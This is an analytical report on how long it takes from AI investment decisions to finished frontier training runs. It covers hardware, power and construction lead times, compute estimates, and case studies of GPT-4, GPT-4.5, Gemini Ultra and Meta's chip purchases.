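# Delays between AI investment decisions and frontier training runs

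## The steps between a spending decision and a finished training run

Companies train the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centers that can need as much electricity as a city. A frontier training run, which trains one of the largest or most capable models of its time, therefore depends on chips, buildings and power supplies that somebody had to commit to months or years earlier.

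OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that it had more than a million users within the first week. If the launch set off a race, with each company spending more and sooner because of its rivals, the race should have led to larger models, but they might not appear in the data from 2023 and 2024 even if the race was intense.

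AI-related sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, grew more than fourfold in 2023, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. But a chip sold in 2023 still had to be installed in a building, receive power and then run for months. GPT-4, OpenAI's big release of that year, had finished training before ChatGPT came out. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, xAI's Grok 3, did not appear until February 2025. A trend line that stays on course through 2023 and 2024 is therefore consistent with either no race or a race whose results had not yet arrived. Telling these apart requires knowing how long the delay is.

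### From decision to release

The sequence begins with a decision and the money to carry it out. Until recently, the large technology companies paid for data centers mostly from the cash their businesses earned, but they are starting to rely more on outside funding. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to cost $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, too much for the companies' own balance sheets. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates that AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Outside investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, so Epoch AI expects spending to grow in steps of perhaps tenfold, with a pause after each to see what it earned. A long delay in one round would then postpone the next.

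The buyer then negotiates a chip order with Nvidia or another supplier and waits for delivery. The wait depends on the supplier's manufacturing capacity as well as the buyer's urgency. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is currently the component in shortest supply. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts a shortage until at least the end of 2027.

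If the company has no room for the chips, it must find a site, obtain permits and put up a building with cooling equipment. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts the time needed for a data center at one to three years, and the time to plan, permit and complete new grid infrastructure at five to fifteen. The power connection is therefore a separate step, and often the slowest. In many jurisdictions a new customer can wait five to ten years for a grid connection. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines around five. Some developers in the United States plan to avoid the queue by generating power on site from natural gas, but because turbines are so scarce, the IEA is not convinced that this is faster for data centers at scale.

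Then technicians install the chips, connect them to each other and test them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first income from it; by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Because of this delay, more chips have been sold than are in use. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the operations per second that one Nvidia H100 chip can perform. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two.

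Pretraining can start only at this point. It is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found a median training time of about 33 days among the models in its dataset with known training times, and cites growth in training times of about 20% a year. Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful and safe enough to release. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. Release comes after evaluations and product work, and a company can also hold back a finished model for its own reasons.

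Many of these steps can overlap. A company can order chips while the building goes up and apply for permits before it has the funding. Very large data centers consist of several buildings, so the first can start operating while crews finish the others, although Epoch AI notes that a developer may prefer to learn from the early buildings before committing to the later ones. Power can also arrive in stages. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start with on-site gas generators and add a grid connection later. The last steps are less flexible, because pretraining needs chips with power and post-training needs a pretrained model.

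Adding up the published durations overstates the delay because the steps overlap. Suppose the chips take 6 months to arrive, the building takes 18 months and the power connection takes 24 months, and installation and training then take 3 months each. Done one after another, these steps take 54 months. If the company starts on chips, building and power at the same time, the training run ends after 30 months, and faster chip delivery would not shorten that. This total delay, from the spending decision to the end of the training run it paid for, is what matters, and it doesn't include the wait until release.

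### How much compute a run uses

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. When the hardware details are known, or can at least be guessed, the calculation is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

During training, chips run well below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs. The share is usually lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

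Take 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, running at 35% of that peak for 90 days. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% of peak the result would be 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^26. Engineers can improve the share of peak, but not by a factor of ten. They can also train for longer, but with 20,000 chips the same run would take 450 days, and newer chips and methods would have overtaken it by then. Big increases in compute therefore have to come from more or better chips, which depend on purchases and construction that began long before the run.

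The inputs for the most important models are often secret. Epoch AI rates its estimate for GPT-4 as "Speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. That label means a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Even Epoch's best rating, "Confident", allows a factor of three. Errors this large could hide the effect of a race that doubled the size of one run, so the evidence has to come from many models together or from cases with unusually good records.

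### Four ways to respond to a rival

A company that wants a larger model than its competitor has four main options. Epoch AI estimates that their lead times, the time between committing to a resource and being able to use it, range from almost nothing for rented chips to four or five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory.

The quickest option is to move existing chips to a larger run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only around 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI could in principle have made its final runs several times larger without new chips, but the experiments are needed to find out which designs are worth training at full scale,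 and the chips may be in different places or in use at different times of the year. Renting capacity that another company already operates is similarly fast. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis with some 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists Google as another customer renting capacity from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Within weeks or months, such a deal can change what a company is able to train, but it doesn't add to the world's stock of chips.

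Buying chips for existing buildings takes longer, and it works only while those buildings have spare space and power. After that, the company has to build data centers. If the grid cannot power them, or chip makers cannot fill its orders, someone must build more power plants or chip factories, and the company may have little control over how quickly that happens.

These differences affect the shape of a race effect as well as its date. A race effect is the part of a change in investment, compute or capability that would not have happened without the competition that followed ChatGPT. Moving chips to a larger run can raise training compute soon after a rival's launch, but a company can raise the share of its chips used for final runs from 10% to 50% only once. Compute then jumps, and its growth falls back to the pace at which new chips arrive. A bend, which is a lasting change in the growth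 rate, needs a sustained increase in purchases and construction, so it should come later. A race that began at the end of 2022 could have produced some jumps in 2023 while leaving the growth rate of compute unchanged for a long time.

Companies also use their chips to run models for customers, so new capacity does not have to go into training. Epoch AI observed in its analysis of GPT-5 that companies had continued to build infrastructure while the growth of training runs slowed. For a time, a race effect could therefore appear in the number of chips but not in the size of the largest run.

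### When the race started

Every estimate of this delay needs a start date, and no single date is correct. The usual choice is the launch of ChatGPT, because it was public, has an exact date, and came before the best-known reactions. Three weeks after the launch, SiliconANGLE (2022), relaying a New York Times report, wrote that Google saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of meetings to prioritize a response. On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a new multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Around the end of that month, Fortune (2023) described a memo, first reported by CNBC, with instructions for one of Google's AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

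These reactions differed. According to press reports, Google redirected managers and researchers, which can speed up a product but does not buy chips. Microsoft (2023) promised to increase its investment in supercomputers for OpenAI. Its announcement is also the best argument for an earlier start, because in it Microsoft calls the deal the third phase of a partnership, after investments in 2019 and 2021, and mentions a 2020 supercomputer that ranked among the world's top five and several large systems built since. Other developers had also already begun imitating GPT-3, a language model OpenAI published in May 2020. Cottier and colleagues describe OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, as an attempt to replicate it.

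Moving the start date moves every predicted date by the same amount. The table uses an illustrative total delay of two years.

| Candidate for the start of the race | Date | Shift from ChatGPT's launch | End of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of GPT-3 | May 2020 | 30 months earlier | May 2022 |
| Launch of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | none | November 2024 |
| Reports of Google's "code red" | December 2022 | less than a month later | December 2024 |
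| Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI | 23 January 2023 | about 2 months later | January 2025 |

The choice among the possible start dates in the winter of 2022–23 hardly matters, because the uncertainty in any total delay is larger than the two months they span. But if the race began with GPT-3 in 2020, its first results were due before ChatGPT's release, and competition caused part of the growth in compute up to 2022. The trend before ChatGPT would then not show how AI develops without a race, and the lack of a bend after 2022 might only mean that the race was already under way. The calculations below count from 30 November 2022, but their results cannot rule out the earlier start.

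Competitors can also react to each other more than once. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red over Google's Gemini (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). Any spending that followed from it has its own delay, and its results will overlap with those of decisions made in 2023 and 2024.

### The three dates of a model

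Datasets are another source of error, because the dates when a model's training starts, when it ends and when the model is released can be most of a year apart. The start of training shows when the chips were ready, and the total delay runs until training ends. The release is when customers and rivals first see the result, and it is usually the only one of the three dates that the developer announces. If a developer does say when training ended, it may mean the end of pretraining, in which case post-training is counted as part of the wait for release.

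Epoch AI dates the more than 3,700 models in its database by their publication, announcement or release. If it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can be off by six months. It has a training time for only 15% of the models. It counts a model as frontier if the model was in the top five by training compute on its release date. A model that was in the top five when its training ended can therefore miss the list if rivals release larger models before its developer releases it.

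Researchers who need the earlier dates usually have to estimate them. Cottier and colleagues started from the publication date and subtracted the training time (33 days if they did not know it) and another 60 days for evaluation and writing. The exact figure mattered little for their subject, the cost of training, but it can matter a great deal for the timing of a race. They made an exception for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, because OpenAI had stated that training finished in August 2022. The 60-day rule would have put the end of training in January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch instead of before it.

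## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5: a run finished before ChatGPT and the next larger one

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 but released it on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. A chart that dates models by release therefore makes GPT-4 look like the first large model of the AI race. OpenAI planned its next larger model, GPT-4.5, in the months after ChatGPT's success, partly around hardware that was already on its way, and released it on 27 February 2025.

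### GPT-4's dates

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. About a year before the launch, it had trained GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, as a test run of the new system, and had fixed the bugs it found. That puts the start of the design work around March 2021 and the test run around March 2022, so the supercomputer went from first designs to first large model in roughly a year. OpenAI then trained GPT-4, and finished in August 2022 according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model.

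The August date is probably right, though OpenAI had a reason to overstate the gap before release, since a long gap suggests careful testing. The company began recruiting outside experts to test the model that month, and more than 50 eventually took part, so a false date would have been easy to expose. Victor and Holmes also wrote in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI had completed GPT-4 earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT became a sensation.

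The start of the design work is the best available proxy for the date of the spending decision, and the total delay from then was about 17 months. The funding began earlier, in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and agreed to build it a very large supercomputer, according to The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips in a pricey supercomputer* (2023). Microsoft had no such machine then and wasn't sure that Azure could host one without breaking. The first supercomputer to result was the 2020 machine. Altman told Microsoft that building and using earlier systems had taught OpenAI enough to specify its "dream system", which Microsoft then built.

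GPT-4 needed a newer machine, which secondhand reports put at 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Microsoft's second investment, in 2021, came at about the right time to pay for it, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published which investment paid for which chips. If the relevant decision was Microsoft's 2019 promise, the total delay was about three years. Both investments came long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

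### What ChatGPT could still change

By the time ChatGPT came out, OpenAI could no longer change the number of chips in GPT-4's pretraining run, the length of the run, or most of the training text, which dated from no later than September 2021. It could still change the post-training, but that stage was too small to alter the model's total compute by much. Until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

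ChatGPT did affect this stage, because OpenAI used data from it and other earlier models to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. On OpenAI's internal tests of how well models avoid inventing facts, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on open-ended questions and 29 points higher when it had to keep to a given text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's data from that of the larger model.

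ChatGPT had less influence on GPT-4's exam results, which drew much of the news coverage when the model launched. OpenAI wrote that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve exam performance and could lower it. So GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, is mostly evidence about decisions made in 2021 and 2022. Later work may still have improved the model somewhat. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested only early versions for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI said the final version could handle longer texts and solve some problems better.

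The release date was also still open, and ChatGPT could have made it earlier or later. It gave OpenAI a popular product for the new model and a strong commercial reason to release it quickly. It also gave the company a reason to wait, because OpenAI was worried about racing between developers. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the details of the release would affect racing, and they predicted that a further delay of six months would reduce it, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI released the model in March without that delay.

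### Seven months of testing or seven months of work

OpenAI described the wait before GPT-4's release in two ways. In the system card, it wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, partly because of concern about racing. In the announcement, it wrote that it had spent six months aligning the model, and that the results included better factual accuracy and easier steering. The system card suggests that OpenAI held back a finished product, while the announcement sounds more like a description of ordinary product development.

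The safety work is well documented. The outside testers probed the model in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and OpenAI retrained it in response. In OpenAI's own tests, the finished GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI was still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

But OpenAI could not have sold the model as it came out of pretraining. It needed carefully constructed prompts even to answer a question. The expert testers found it so hard to use that OpenAI gave them a version with some post-training instead. At least some of the seven months therefore went to work that any company would have had to do, however little it cared about safety. OpenAI's documents don't make it possible to separate this work from the safety work, because the same reinforcement learning trained the model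 both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests.

If most of the wait before release was optional, a company under pressure could cut it from seven months to perhaps two or three without training anything new. Anyone looking for a race effect in release dates would then see a speed-up, even though compute had grown no faster.

### Other models of 2023

Like GPT-4, Claude was trained months before its release. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, finished training a first version in the summer of 2022 and held it back until March 2023.

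LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, is less clear-cut. Meta dates its training to between December 2022 and February 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. But Meta's researchers wrote in their paper that they had used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months to develop the models, so the project was under way by around September 2022. LLaMA was also small. Its largest version has 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion word fragments. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per fragment, that comes to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4.

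OpenAI itself began work on a new model, code-named Arrakis, around the time of ChatGPT's launch. The model was supposed to make the chatbot cheaper to run. Victor and Holmes add that success would have shown Microsoft, which was then finishing a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, how fast OpenAI could produce new models. OpenAI had dropped Arrakis by the middle of 2023, with nothing to release. The attempt still shows that a company with chips already installed could start on a new model almost at once.

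Models from late 2023 more plausibly resulted from the race. Inflection announced Inflection-2 that November, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about half its estimate for GPT-4. Even if competition was the only reason for the run, it would not have changed the record for the largest training run.

### The cluster behind GPT-4.5

Members of the GPT-4.5 team discussed the project in a recorded talk in April 2025, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarised on the 14th. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes one of them as saying that the project began "basically two years ago or so", when OpenAI already knew that a big new cluster was coming. Work started about a year before the training run, which probably began in May 2024. Both statements imply that the project began in the spring of 2023, a few months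 after ChatGPT's release.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the order for the cluster, so its date is not publicly known, and the team did not name the cluster. It was most likely at a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI uses as the basis for its estimate of GPT-4.5's cost. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, which relies mainly on satellite images, reports that workers began clearing land for the first building in June 2021 and that the building was operating by late April 2023, with an estimated capacity of 29,000 H100-equivalents. The April date closely fits the team's recollection of a new cluster in the spring of 2023.

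If Goodyear is the right place, the decision to build came at least 17 months before ChatGPT. It may not have been a decision about AI, because Microsoft builds data centers for all kinds of customers and could have chosen the chips much later. The best clue about the chips is a multi-year agreement that Nvidia announced on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, under which Azure was to add tens of thousands of A100 and H100 chips (HPCwire, *NVIDIA Teams with Microsoft to Build Massive Cloud AI Computer*, 2022). Some of those H100s may have gone to Goodyear. Microsoft could also have ordered Goodyear's chips after it increased its commitment to OpenAI in January 2023, which would still have left 16 months until the run.

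The total delay therefore depends on which of these decisions funded the run. If training ended in September 2024, the delay was about 39 months from the clearing of the land, 22 months from the Nvidia agreement and 20 months from Microsoft's January investment. The decision to construct the building probably came before ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the decision to buy the chips did, so competition may have made GPT-4.5 larger, but no public evidence shows by how much.

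### A slow start and a difficult run

OpenAI did not start training GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, as soon as the new building was ready. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was behind schedule and that Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* includes extracts, and Griffin (2025) repeats the account at greater length in *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*. In the Journal's account, Arrakis was a mid-2023 training run that tested a new design for Orion, and it ran so slowly that a larger run would have taken far too long. Victor and Holmes give Arrakis a different purpose and an earlier start, but it failed in 2023 in both accounts.

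OpenAI then changed the design and looked for better data. It paid programmers and mathematicians to write new material and generated more with its own models. After some smaller runs in early 2024, it began the large one in May. That month, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", without naming it. If the Goodyear building was ready in April 2023, the successful run started about a year later. Installing chips may have taken part of that year, but the failed test and the search for data would have delayed the model even if every chip had been in place.

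The run needed more chips than any single cluster could supply. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the April talk that the team had to train across several clusters and change how it tracked the model's state. The chips also failed often. Deciphr AI quotes the team as saying that failure rates are high when a hardware generation is new and fall as engineers learn its faults. OpenAI started the run with known, unsolved problems because waiting for a perfect system would have delayed it further.

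One software bug produced several seemingly unrelated symptoms. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library that the training code partly relied on. Fixing it removed all the symptoms. According to Griffin, researchers also found that their data was less varied than they had thought, but only after the large run had begun. The small runs had not revealed this, and the team added new data while training continued.

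GPT-4 had been much easier to train. OpenAI said that run was more stable than any of its earlier ones, and it had predicted the model's final error rate from runs that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, played down the difference. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company often stops runs to diagnose them and then restarts them, and had done so with GPT-4 too. He also said the gap between the two models was long partly because OpenAI had put much of its effort into reasoning models.

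Sources disagree about when training ended. OODA Loop's *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* (2024) relays a report that researchers held a happy hour in September 2024 to celebrate the end of training. Epoch AI also considers September likely. According to Griffin, however, OpenAI expected in May that the run would last through November. Both accounts can be true if the run went faster than planned, or if the researchers were celebrating only the end of pretraining.

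| Stage | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | around March 2021 | around spring 2023 |
| Test runs | around March 2022 (GPT-3.5) | mid-2023 and early 2024 |
| Final run begins | between spring and summer 2022 | probably May 2024 |
| Training ends | August 2022 | probably September 2024 |
| Release | 14 March 2023 | 27 February 2025 |
| Wait until release | about 7 months | about 5 months |

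### Reception beside the reasoning models

In the same September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. When GPT-4.5 came out five months later, customers could compare it with o1, its smaller successor o3-mini and rival models of the same type. The results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) show how far it had fallen behind on some tasks:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
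|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, on all of these tests, but a small reasoning model did far better in mathematics. GPT-4.5 was also 15 to 30 times as expensive as GPT-4o, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, and OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep offering the model to developers. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. At launch, OpenAI's technical paper described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", but the company deleted the statement within hours.

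Chen maintained that the larger run had brought the same returns as earlier increases in scale. But a researcher admitted in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* to having expected the benefits of this round of scaling to be more obvious. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been a disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

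Competition may therefore have held back the growth of training runs as well as encouraging it, since it can lead a company to buy more chips but also give it reasons to use fewer of them in its largest run. Griffin describes teams working on new products fighting with Orion's researchers over scarce computing power. Later, when rivals were ahead in coding, OpenAI focused on reasoning training for a smaller model, which became GPT-5, because a larger one would have taken too long.

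### How fast compute grew between the two

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25, only about three times as much. The GPT-4.5 figure is weak evidence here because Epoch derived it from benchmark scores, using the relation between scores and compute in other models. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error reached a factor of 5. The method underestimates the compute of a large model with disappointing scores, which may have happened with GPT-4.5.

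The hardware gives a higher answer. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI wrote that it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its FLOP. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the duration at 90 to 165 days. With each chip at 10^15 operations per second and 35% of peak, the two ends of those ranges give:

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

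100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 14.3 million seconds ≈ 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The geometric midpoint is about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 11 times GPT-4's compute. This agrees with Chen's description of GPT-4.5 as the next order of magnitude, although he counted efficiency improvements as well as compute. However, the cluster may have been smaller than this estimate assumes. Epoch's newer page on Goodyear lists only 29,000 H100-equivalents there until January 2025, after the run had probably ended. Clusters elsewhere could have made up the difference. With those 29,000 alone, the same calculation gives 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

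GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were released 1.96 years apart, and their training runs ended about 2.08 years apart if the GPT-4.5 run ended in September 2024. The middle estimate, an 11-fold increase, is equivalent to growth of 11^(1/1.96) ≈ 3.4 times per year measured between releases, or 11^(1/2.08) ≈ 3.2 times per year measured between the ends of training.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year, by release | Growth per year, by end of training |
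|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 (from benchmarks) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 × 10^26 (hardware, low) | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.3 × 10^26 (hardware, middle) | 11 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 5.0 × 10^26 (hardware, high) | 24 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Using end-of-training dates instead of release dates changes the growth rate very little, because the gap between the two was about the same for both models. If GPT-4.5's training run lasted until November, the middle estimate falls to 2.9. Uncertainty about compute matters much more. The table treats Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute as exact, but if the true figure were half or double that, the middle growth rate based on end-of-training dates would be 4.4 or 2.3, respectively.

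None of this looks like a sudden acceleration at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute usually grows around 100-fold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. Over the 34 months between the publication of GPT-3 and the release of GPT-4, that works out to about fivefold a year. Only the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 matches that rate.

Dating by release causes bigger errors when a dataset uses release dates for some models and end-of-training dates for others. If a researcher uses the end of training for GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed it, and the release date for GPT-4.5, the gap grows to about two and a half years. The middle estimate of growth then falls to 2.6-fold a year, a slowdown from the earlier pace. With GPT-4's release date and the end of training for GPT-4.5, the gap is a year and a half and growth is fivefold a year, unchanged from the earlier pace.

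Sorting models by release date also puts GPT-4 in the wrong period. A comparison of models released before and after 30 November 2022 would count GPT-4's hundredfold increase over GPT-3 as growth during the race, although OpenAI finished the run more than three months before that date. The later period would then begin with a large jump that competition after ChatGPT could not have caused, and GPT-4.5 would look like a slowdown within the race.

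## Gemini and Llama 3: runs on chips already owned or on order

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 20 months after it. Both models probably took more compute to train than GPT-4. Neither company could have finished so soon if it had first had to design a chip or find a building site. Google used chips it had been installing since 2020. Meta used Nvidia H100s, which it had begun ordering in large numbers around the autumn of 2022 for recommending short videos.

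### Google pools its teams and chips

On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Research's Brain team to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. In a message to staff published the same day, Demis Hassabis, who leads the combined laboratory, said it would bring together the two teams' talent and Google's computing power (Google DeepMind, 2023).

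Google had been spreading its chips over competing projects. Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, told Latent Space in February 2026 that Brain, other groups in Google Research, and DeepMind had all been building large models separately. His interviewer recalled a former OpenAI executive who later worked at Google saying that OpenAI would bet everything on one project, while everyone at Google had a quota of compute. Dean somewhat agreed. He had written a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and proposing a single joint model, which became Gemini.

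Dean did not date the memo, so it is unclear when the project began. Google (2024) calls Gemini the merged team's first mission, but also says the model was already in training at the I/O conference on 10 May 2023. The twenty days between the merger and the conference were very little time to design a large model, prepare its data and start training. Hassabis also said that the leaders of the two laboratories had been coordinating for months. The project therefore probably began in the winter or early spring, before the formal merger. The model in training that May may have been a smaller Gemini rather than Ultra.

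Google introduced Gemini 1.0 in three sizes on 6 December 2023 and opened Ultra, the largest, to paying subscribers on 8 February 2024. It published Ultra's benchmark results in December, so pretraining must have ended by then, at most 12 months after ChatGPT's launch and less than eight months after the merger.

### Why Google could enlarge a run quickly

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPU v4 chips in several data centers, according to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), which does not give the number of chips. Google designs its TPUs, or Tensor Processing Units, for machine learning. According to *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), the company had deployed dozens of TPU v4 supercomputers with 4,096 chips each, including eight for outside customers. Google had begun designing the TPU v4 around 2018, two years before OpenAI published GPT-3.

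A rough calculation shows how many of these machines Ultra needed. Epoch AI's model database puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second. If one supercomputer runs at half its peak for 100 days, it performs:

4,096 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Ten supercomputers would therefore have been enough. Half of peak performance is a reasonable assumption for these chips, since the training run for Google's earlier PaLM model sustained 57.8% over 50 days.

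Google already used about that much capacity for language models. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch, large language models accounted for 31% of training on TPU v4 chips. If Google had three dozen of the supercomputers and kept 28 for itself, this share equaled almost nine whole machines. But it ran mostly smaller jobs on them. On a sample day in November 2022, only 8% of the groups of chips assigned to a job had 2,048 chips or more, and hardly any had more than 3,072. Google could get most of the capacity it needed for Ultra by combining chips that it was already paying to run on smaller jobs.

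Moving this capacity did not require a purchase or a new building. Each TPU v4 supercomputer consists of 64 blocks of 64 chips, linked by optical switches that can change which blocks are connected. Google's scheduling software can therefore assemble a large group from idle blocks anywhere in the machine. With the previous generation, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait until 256 neighbouring chips were free.

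The remaining chips were harder to take. About a quarter of the training went to recommendation models, which Google uses in advertising, search and YouTube, so a larger language model could have cost the company revenue elsewhere. Google also had to make several supercomputers work as one machine to train Ultra, and the more chips a run has, the more often one of them fails. Its engineers kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory so that training could resume quickly after a failure. This and other changes raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97% in the largest job. The engineers also had to find chips that produced wrong results without any error message, a fault they expected to disturb the run every week or two.

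After pooling its TPU v4s, Google needed newer chips for another increase of this size. Jouppi and colleagues say that designing, building and deploying a new machine-learning supercomputer takes two years or more. A machine that Google began designing the day after ChatGPT's launch would not have been ready before the end of 2024.

### Meta's order for short videos

In an April 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive how he had known in 2022 that the company would need H100s. Zuckerberg said the need came from Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook. Meta had mostly shown people posts from accounts they followed, which meant choosing from thousands of items. To compete with TikTok, it had to choose from hundreds of millions, and it didn't have enough chips to train the models for this as quickly as it wanted. Zuckerberg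 decided to order twice as many chips as Reels and the rest of the feed needed. He expected the extra chips to be useful for training large models of some kind, though probably also for recommending content.

Patel gave the year 2022 in his question, but Zuckerberg confirmed the approximate date in another interview that month. The interviewer in The Verge's *Q&A* suggested that he must have placed the big Nvidia order in the fall of 2022, when Meta's share price had fallen to around $90. Zuckerberg replied, "It was around then, yeah," and added that he wished he could claim more foresight.

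Zuckerberg's explanation of this decision is more credible because he admits to having been caught short, and Meta's financial documents support him. In its results of 26 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta (2022) forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, up from $32–33 billion in 2022. It attributed substantially all of the growth to AI capacity. Meta planned this increase even though its quarterly profit had just fallen by 52%, as CFO Dive (2022) reported. Extracts from the call with investors in MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 3Q'22 Earnings Update* (2022) also connect the plans with recommendations, as one improvement to its recommendation models had increased watch time by 15%.

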